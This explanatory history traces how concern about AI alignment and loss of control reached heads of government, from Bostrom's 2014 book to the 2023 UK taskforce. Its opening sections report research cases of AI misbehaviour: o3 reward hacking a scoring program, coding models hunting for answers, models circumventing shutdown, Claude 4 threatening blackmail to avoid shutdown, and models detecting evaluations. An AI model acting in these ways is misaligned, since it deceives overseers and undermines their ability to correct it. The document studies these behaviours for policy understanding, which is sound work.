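# How the risks of advanced AI reached heads of government, and how they were explained

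## The technical concern and the routes by which it reaches leaders

AI alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and is also the name of the field that studies how to do this. A system is misaligned when it acts on aims its developers did not intend, whether or not harm follows. In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener already worried that people might lose control of capable machines. Some researchers now consider such a loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. Between 2014 and 2026 the worry moved from books and technical papers into prime ministers' speeches, summit declarations and the UN Security Council. The argument behind it has four steps, some of which are better supported by evidence than others.

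### The argument for worrying

Programmers write ordinary software by spelling out what it should do. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment written for governments, explains how developers train general-purpose AI instead (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They first expose a network of adjustable connections to an enormous number of examples. They then refine the resulting model, partly by rewarding outputs they like and penalising those they don't, while an algorithm adjusts the connections to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings for conversation, and from an automatic check for mathematics or code. Developers can describe the aims they want the model to have, but they can't program them in directly. The model acquires whatever tendencies scored well in training, and developers have to test it to find out what those are.

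The second step is that what developers reward can differ from what they want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a clear example. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time the code and compare its result with a known correct answer. o3's code found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the function that kept the timing accurate. This made the code appear almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so it had not misunderstood the request. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking. It occurred in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks, but in every run on one task. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost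 no difference.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found the same behavior in newer models. Gui gave coding models from several developers twenty hard tasks in a sealed environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, first in the project's version history, then in the raw storage beneath it, then across the whole disk. Such attempts were rare on easy problems. Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers, and sees no sign of intelligence in it. That may well be right, and it fits the second step, since the models would have learned something from the reward that nobody meant to teach. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored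 it and went to the old spot.

Serious disagreement starts at step three. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running and keeps its aim, so a capable system with the wrong aim would have a reason to avoid shutdown or correction, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. This is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many aims at once, including respect for human wishes, and that those could outweigh staying switched on. The argument also has to hold in the cases that matter, where continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would defeat many aims.

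The experiments don't convince Thorstad either. In the most thorough one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply brought two of them down to 2% or less, but left xAI's Grok 4 at 72%. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that neither the theory nor the experiments come close to showing that catastrophic systems would be hard to switch off. This seems a fair verdict on what anyone has demonstrated. But as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues, such critiques leave the safety concern standing and change what the evidence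 has to show. One test in which a model writes about avoiding shutdown is not enough to establish that it has a lasting goal.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system becomes harder to supervise the more its abilities exceed its supervisor's, especially when it works at machine scale and speed. The paper also considers recursive self-improvement plausible, where AI systems help build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. That would leave people very little time to notice a problem and react. Developers already use AI to oversee AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that human operators may struggle to verify the AI overseer.

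Developers and governments run evaluations to test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, but some models detect that they are probably being tested. This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, for the UK's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving system were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

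The first two steps have solid evidence, the third still rests largely on argument, and evidence for the fourth is growing. People who fully agree on the first two can still disagree strongly about the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time.

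### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

"AI risk" covers several different risks, though officials often talk about it as one. Shah and colleagues usefully sort the risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person intends it, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. An ordinary malfunction causes harm that nobody intended, such as a blackout when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it didn't register that the line needed maintenance. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Researchers most often discuss misalignment as the cause, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine control.

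Some of the confusion comes from the experts. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under "malfunctions", in the same chapter as invented facts and faulty code. This is a defensible way to organise a long report, but a minister who sees only the heading could easily conclude that loss of control is a matter of product quality.

The distinction matters because misuse, malfunction and misalignment call for different remedies. Developers counter misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous abilities and guarding the model from theft. They counter malfunctions with standard safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release. Misalignment calls for oversight that still works when the system may be evading it. These remedies can conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people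 who want something terrible, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Real events don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test by the UK institute in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. This was not misuse, because the testers had not asked for it, and it was much more serious than a wrong answer. It was also not loss of control in the sense above, because the institute could still stop its riskiest tests and tighten security.

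Experts also disagree about what counts as loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some writers mean a sudden breakout by a powerful system, while others mean a gradual increase in dependence, in which people stop exercising real oversight. Some definitions assume superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, worry that without a workable definition policymakers will raise false alarms over small incidents and miss the early signs of large ones.

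### Who gets into the room

Most heads of government will never read the papers behind the technical concern. They hear about it from visitors and staff, often in a short meeting between two others. It is hard to say which of these encounters changes a leader's mind. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, notes that little is known about what policymakers weigh when they legislate on AI. It is easier to say what each route can convey.

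Science advisers and civil servants have the best access. They write the brief, sit in on the meeting, and can answer the leader's later questions. They can distinguish misuse from loss of control, and compare AI with the other risks that compete for the same funding. But they often lack first-hand knowledge. Bengio and colleagues stress how little policymakers can see of how companies build, test and safeguard their most advanced models, especially those used only internally. Few specialists go into government, either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) puts the share of new AI PhDs in the United States who do so at under 1%. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, partly to fill that gap.

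Company executives are the only visitors who can describe to a leader a model that nobody outside their company has used, but this means that nobody else in the room can check what they say. They also have products to sell and rules to influence, so the leader has to wonder whether a warning is partly advertising and whether a reassurance can be trusted. A half-hour meeting is too short to settle either question.

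Independent scientists usually have less to gain. One of them can explain the difference between a reward and a goal in five minutes, using o3's copied answer as the example. The spread of expert opinion is much harder to convey. A leader who meets one eminent researcher hears one judgement, and because experts are so divided, whoever chooses which experts the leader meets largely determines the message.

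Campaign groups give leaders a specific request and some idea of how voters feel about it, both of which scientists tend to leave out. But they struggle to convey the range of AI risks. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found much work on everyday problems, such as models that fail on noisy data or under deliberate attack. They fear that if people equate AI safety with existential risk, those who doubt that risk will resist safety measures altogether. A minister who hears only about extinction, and doesn't believe it, might dismiss the other risks too.

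The scientists, executives and campaigners who visit leaders have ties to one another. The steering committee of the Singapore Consensus included university scientists, a Singapore government agency, the industry's Frontier Model Forum and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the campaign group ControlAI also contributed. When a scientist, an executive and a campaigner all tell a leader the same thing, they may have reached that view independently or through discussions with one another.

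An expert report can set out experts' disagreements in full, which a single visitor rarely manages. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. The report makes no policy recommendations, which protects its writers from the charge of lobbying but leaves a leader without a next step. What reaches the meeting is an adviser's summary of a very long document, and the summary carries over the report's framing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a policy brief from Delft, objected that the first edition's technical framing treats people and organisations as an afterthought, when accidents come from the way people, organisations and technology interact.

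A live demonstration is quick to understand, even for someone without technical training. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor meant to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But viewers can't see how carefully the researchers arranged the situation, how often the model behaves otherwise, or whether it would do the same outside a test.

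In a crisis exercise, officials practice responding to an invented emergency. They can find out who has the authority to act and how quickly they must decide, which is hard to learn from a briefing. But the scenario assumes the emergency happens, so they learn nothing about how likely it is. An exercise also takes hours, and a leader who sends a deputy gets only a summary.

### From paper to declaration

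A claim that survives the meeting typically passes from a research paper into a briefing note, then into a speech, and finally into a text that several governments negotiate. It gets shorter at each step, for a different reason each time.

In a research paper, the concern comes with qualifications. METR reports o3's cheating task by task, warns that its count may be too low, and calls the behaviour so far relatively benign. Someone writing a briefing note has a page or two and a reader who must make a decision, so they leave out the method and any doubt that would not change that decision.

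Casper and colleagues condensed their own work in a note for policymakers. In their main report, they describe how the testing group Apollo Research found one Claude model so prone to remark on being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. They add that nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test. In the note, they call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. This is a fair summary, but someone who reads only the note will not learn about the Apollo case or the open question.

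The person drafting the note can also affect how alarming a risk sounds by how they word it. A 10% chance that something happens tends to sound more alarming than a 90% chance that it doesn't, though the two are equivalent.

Listeners cannot reread a speech, so speechwriters cut ranges and conditional clauses first and keep a single image or figure. A head of government also speaks for ministries that want investment and growth, so the speech usually has to cover AI's dangers and its promise in the same paragraph.

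A declaration is a text that governments endorse jointly and that creates no legal duty. Any delegation can object to any word, so a claim about AI risk can be only as strong as the least willing signatory will accept. Negotiators can weaken the claim by using a vaguer noun, or by adding other delegations' concerns until it is only a phrase in a longer document.

Legal drafting can broaden a claim by dropping a condition. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 statement in which international experts use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and pose catastrophic and existential risks. A 2025 US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers a system that deviates from rules set by its designers or operators, or pursues goals they did not intend. The bill's definition does not require that control be hard to regain. Read literally, it would cover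 o3's copied answer.

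## First mentions in government, 2014 to 2022

Some years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few people introduced governments to the idea that very capable AI might escape human control. The best known of them was a philosopher.

### A book and two open letters

Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that researchers should learn to control a superintelligent machine before anyone builds one. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book that summer. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described Bostrom as "a philosopher of remarkable influence".

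In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute (2015) credits the meeting with helping to launch a safety research programme that Musk backed. That month Stephen Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on keeping AI reliable and beneficial. The letter asked little of governments, but a second one in July called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Diplomats had been holding informal talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they had no comparable forum for discussing superintelligence.

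### A side event in New York

Bostrom first spoke at the UN on 7 October 2015, at an event mainly about national plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Georgia's mission had organised it with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. The full title of UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) lists "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence" last. The other speaker on AI was Max Tegmark, a physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. His talk starts almost two hours into the recording, and Bostrom's follows twenty minutes later. In *AI safety at the United Nations*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the two had come to talk about how to avoid AI risk. The Future of Humanity Institute described the aim more mildly, as making delegates aware of what AI could do and would probably soon be able to do.

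Because this was a side event, delegates did not negotiate or sign a text. Slides from UNICRI (2016) list a follow-up session in October 2016, with a speaker from the technology company 1QBit, and describe a new Centre on AI and Robotics. The centre was to collect knowledge, raise awareness and help policymakers reach "balanced" policies. Before it opened in The Hague, IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* presented it as the source of a frightening warning, although its task was much more modest and included no power to inspect or restrict anything.

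### What the White House heard and wrote

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held public workshops on AI and asked for written comments, of which it received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that was among the first to study how to control advanced AI, collected the comments about safety and the long term in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

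Bostrom's own submission would hardly have frightened anyone. He proposed four research topics that were ready for funding:

- how to supervise a system when human feedback is rare
- how to keep a system from resisting interruption
- how to prevent reward hacking
- how to infer what people value when they don't behave entirely rationally

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public money could help researchers work on aligning AI systems with their users' values before serious problems arose.

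The sceptics mostly responded to the book and its press coverage. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. His objection misses the argument, which depends only on a system pursuing the wrong aim effectively. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the better point that nobody could put a number on the risk, so officials should not talk as if it were known.

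Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. He warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But he also called safety research urgent, and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could no longer oversee them, which was a stronger measure than any on Bostrom's list.

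In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described how recursive self-improvement might end with people losing control of their destiny or dying out. It traced this fear to science fiction and to "influential industry leaders", and did not mention researchers at that point. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

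They gave two reasons. One was that general AI, able to match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, that is, before late 2036. But the report cites a survey Bostrom co-wrote, in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Those researchers could agree with the letter only if they placed nearly all of that chance between late 2036 and 2040.

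The council had reasons to distrust the survey. It noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss, and that most AI forecasts since 1950 had put general AI about twenty years off. That record is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't support "very unlikely".

Their other reason was that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the government should tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones. This was sensible in 2016, since research on reward hacking would be useful either way. But the right policy on access to information did depend on whether the fears were justified. They worried that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. A government that expected dangerous systems might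 have sought a right to know what companies were building, but the council recommended only that industry keep the government updated.

It also asked its own AI subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report to senior officials. Barack Obama described much the same plan in a *Wired* interview quoted by MIRI. He called general AI "a reasonably long way away" and said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, but he also saw some "prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. He thought that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would "figure it out". One source he named for the concern was "folks like Elon Musk".

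MIRI called the council's report "very promising", mostly because it recommended research on long-term capabilities at all. Hibbard (2016) was much less positive in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The council's report compares AI's promise to that of mobile computing, but Hibbard thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison. Hibbard suspected that the report's writers knew this and didn't want to alarm the public.

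### "Concrete Problems" in official hands

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, was the technical paper that spread most widely that year. Its first author was Dario Amodei, then at Google and later the head of Anthropic. He and his colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted to discuss accidents without relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, so they used the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new methods. Habits it had learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office. It would have to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although people could check such choices only occasionally. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.

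"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was an effective way to reach officials. Amodei spoke at one of the White House workshops, and the National Science and Technology Council reprinted the paper's full list of problems. Alex Kozak of X, Google's former research lab, told the White House that these were the right challenges for companies to keep in mind.

But the council then summed up the list as the problem of giving machines "common sense". That describes the wet mop example, but not the robot that switches off its vision. The robot has found an effective way to earn its reward, and a better understanding of the world could help it find others. OpenAI's o3 later showed this kind of failure when it cheated despite understanding METR's request. Someone who thought the problem was a lack of common sense could expect it to fade as systems became more capable, but the argument for misalignment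 implies that it could get worse.

British MPs cited the same paper alongside a claim, taken from a BBC story, that Google DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch". This was the research on interruption that Bostrom had described to the White House. The researchers were working on a harder problem than building a switch. They wanted a learning system that people could interrupt repeatedly without teaching it to avoid the interruptions. The MPs' report includes that explanation, but most readers will remember the term "kill switch".

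### Parliament asks whose job it is

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee started its inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened with Musk's phrase "summoning the demon". Members brought up *Terminator* and *Demolition Man*, and at one point Blackwood had to draw the session back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

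Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute said that surveyed experts typically thought human-level AI was as likely as not by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. Reasonable people disagreed, he said, about whether it would be easy or hard to make machines act in line with human interests, and the government shouldn't simply assume it would be easy.

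He wanted the MPs to support research, and near-term rules that would still work if systems became much more powerful. He did not ask for a law to settle the long-term questions, which he said it was too early to attempt. Blackwood asked whether it was also too early for research on checking that a learning system does what it should. He replied that for most technologies it would be, because research gets easier once there is something to study, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme. This answers the White House's argument that the same policies would do whether or not the long-term concern is real, because some preparation is worth starting early only if it is.

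The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) was published on 12 October, the same date as the White House report. The introduction includes Hawking's warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The conclusions mention this concern only as "safety", at the end of a list that also includes bias, privacy and accountability. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector. It wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission could have examined the long-term risks, and its work would have included advising on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

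The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. It never created the proposed standing commission. In 2018 ministers set up an Office for AI, which dealt largely with growth and adoption, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

### From the OECD to the National AI Strategy

The concern was slower to appear in international texts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 after consulting experts from governments, companies, universities and unions. Its 36 members and six other countries signed up. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse, and safeguards should allow for human decisions. A month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, and many governments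 have borrowed the OECD's wording. The OECD principles cover misuse and malfunction reasonably well, but do not mention general AI or the possibility that a system might work against the people overseeing it.

British ministers were more direct, saying in the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The vocabulary came from the research field and had reached Westminster by 2016, when an MP asked Cotton-Barratt about "value alignment". The statement appears in the strategy's last section before "Next steps", long after the pages on finance, trade and computing power.

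The accompanying commitments were mainly about finding out more. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, including a check on how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would monitor progress more closely and work with the security agencies to treat both narrow and general AI as a top-level security issue. When ChatGPT appeared fourteen months later, Britain still had no public body dedicated to testing the most capable models.

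### Why so little followed

The simplest explanation is that no existing system seemed dangerous. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, could only play Go. Nick Jennings, who had recently been a government chief scientific adviser, told MPs that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Officials also worried about having too little AI. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said this was his biggest fear about the technology.

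But fully autonomous weapons did not exist either, according to the evidence that Innovate UK, a government agency, gave the MPs. The Pentagon had nevertheless required senior officials to review such weapons since 2012, and diplomats were meeting about them in Geneva. Defence ministries and arms control diplomats already dealt with weapons and could add one more kind, but nobody in government had a comparable responsibility for AI. Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation foundation Nesta, wrote of AI governance in 2016 that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The comparison is imperfect because armed drones were already in use and anyone could picture the next step. Even so, the lack of a dangerous system is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

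Making an official body responsible for the issue would not have been enough. The US government gave its AI subcommittee the job of watching for milestones, and the British government later gave a similar job to the Office for AI. One milestone researchers suggested to the White House was a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then apply this to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. By 2022 large language models could translate between many languages and write verse without separate training for each task. The council had asked for reports to senior officials but had not worked out what those officials should do once a milestone was reached.

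The lack of a dangerous system explains fairly well why governments did not regulate AI, which Cotton-Barratt had not asked them to do anyway. It is a weaker excuse for doing so little of the less demanding preparation he did ask for. That probably had more to do with nobody in government being responsible for it.

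## From open letters to heads of government, late 2022 to October 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let ministers and their staff try a general-purpose AI system themselves. A much more capable model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. By that September, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity had appeared in a British government statement, a UN Security Council meeting and the European Commission president's annual speech. American officials mostly kept the idea out of their official texts, but it was Joe Biden who put new legal duties on AI companies late that year.

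### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letters, published another, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and would later lead the *International AI Safety Report*. His institute publicised his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

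The letter made its case in four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". It did not explain how successors to GPT-4 would cause that loss of control, and left the explanation to Bostrom's book and other works cited in a footnote. The same footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of its authors, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, promptly objected that the letter fed hype about imaginary minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

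The signatories were much more specific about remedies. They asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. No major lab paused and no government ordered one to. Some of the smaller requests reappeared in Biden's executive order seven months later, but other people had proposed them too, so the letter may not be the reason they were included.

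At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work that made systems like ChatGPT possible. He had once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Leaders who suspected company executives of using such warnings as advertising would find it hard to suspect Hinton, because he had just given up his job.

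### What Biden saw

Biden's first real lesson came from his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She took a laptop into the Oval Office in March or April (accounts differ) and opened ChatGPT. In an interview with Steven Levy of Wired, which Ben's Bites reproduced, she recalled the prompts, which were to explain an old lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey to a first grader, then to write a Supreme Court brief about the case and a song about it in the style of Bruce Springsteen. Her team also generated a picture of Biden's dog at the presidential desk. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that Biden also saw deepfake videos of himself. Prabhakar thought the main change was in his sense of urgency.

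Such a demonstration clearly shows what a system can draft or forge, but it can't show what a more capable successor might do if its aims were wrong. Prabhakar doesn't describe anyone explaining that risk to him.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran the administration's AI policy, had his own briefing that spring. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile, says he invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped to set up. They told him that the new tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and mimic a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris said that society had already lost one battle with AI, over social media.

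In October, Reed was still using the three-second figure when he described Biden's alarm to reporters (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). Biden kept describing social media as the mistake he did not want to repeat.

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Fortune, 2023). The official readout lists risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values" (White House, 2023). It does not explicitly mention extinction or loss of control, though its phrase "current and potential risks" could include them. Later that month, two of the four executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a warning about extinction.

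Biden told them that companies must make sure their products are safe before release. He repeated this in June, and it shaped the executive order in October. The rule is sound for malfunctions and many kinds of misuse, but it fits misalignment less well, because a company can run a dangerous system internally for months without releasing it.

### "Quite wrong" and "existential threats"

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that he had yet to name it. Altman replied, "if this technology goes wrong,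 it can go quite wrong," a remark quoted in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023).

Nobody had misled the senators, but the discussion had moved from extinction to employment, and then to no specific risk. Altman was clearer in his request for a federal agency to license the most capable models. In July the same subcommittee heard Bengio, Amodei and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Amodei focused on biological weapons. He feared that within two or three years models could help many more people make them.

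Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May. In a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), the four said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Britain's 2021 AI strategy had mentioned the long-term risk of non-aligned AI near the end of the document, but existential danger was now on the agenda of a prime minister's meeting.

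The statement does not explain what the threats were, how likely anyone thought they were, or who had raised them. The sentences around it are optimistic in tone: AI could "positively transform humanity", Britain would stay "agile" in its regulation, and the safety measures under discussion were voluntary ones the labs were already considering.

The hosts' priorities probably explain much of the difference in wording. A change of visitors can't explain much of it, because Altman and Amodei had also attended the White House meeting less than three weeks earlier. American officials had spent months on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was about discrimination, privacy and unfair automated decisions, and the readout of 4 May refers to it twice. Sunak's government wanted to lead international work on AI safety, and a danger to all of humanity is a good reason for such work.

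### The twenty-two-word statement

Six days after the Downing Street meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to rank as a global priority, together with work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but no leader from Meta did. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists other signatories, including professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

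The organisers deliberately kept the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* short. In its preamble, they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern, so that each worried expert would know that the others were worried, and know that the others knew this too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, described the aim in more political terms, as bringing the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can express in public without seeming extreme.

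By that standard it worked very well, in large part because signatories did not have to agree on a remedy. Signatories of the pause letter had to endorse a particular remedy on a particular timetable. Here a researcher who wanted a ban could sign next to an executive who was training the next model. The sentence was also short enough for a speechwriter to use whole, and it mentioned pandemics, which leaders knew a good deal about in May 2023 even if they knew nothing about machine learning. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, drew on that experience when he said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

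The sentence's brevity made it vague. It specifies no mechanism, so it covers both a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and a misaligned system that resists correction, although these call for different defences. It also gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in two could sign in good conscience, and so could someone who put it at one in a thousand, which amounts to eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. "Mitigating" could mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban.

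Listeners tended to read more into the comparison than the signatories had said. The signatories had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as priorities, without claiming that the risk from AI was as large as the risk of nuclear war, or as well understood. But the center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) opened by asking whether AI was a threat "along the lines of" the other two. The wording made it easy to forget that nobody could offer a record for AI like that of pandemics and nuclear weapons, which have killed people in known ways and known numbers.

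### A taskforce with one researcher

The Downing Street statement had mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, meant partly to improve public services with AI and partly to work on safety. In June, Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chairman. Two months earlier, Hogarth had written an essay for the Financial Times urging a slowdown in the race to build what he called God-like AI. According to the official announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, so in Britain the comparison with pandemics extended to how the government organised its work on AI.

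The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was renamed in September, describes what Hogarth found when he arrived. The science department employed about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in "frontier AI", the term officials were adopting for the most capable general-purpose models. Rajkumar had interrupted his PhD to join in April. The team's combined experience at the frontier grew from three years to more than 50 in eleven weeks, and to 150 by the end of October, according to *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023). Adding up everyone's years is a generous way to measure expertise, but the change was still very fast.

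The taskforce's new name came with a narrower purpose. A minister told the UK Parliament that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. Hogarth argued that a neutral party had to run these evaluations, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Both of his examples were risks of misuse. An AI system might write software well enough to help with cyberattacks, or model biology well enough to help make a weapon. By October the taskforce also had partners working on deceptive behaviour in AI systems, which is much closer to the original worry about control.

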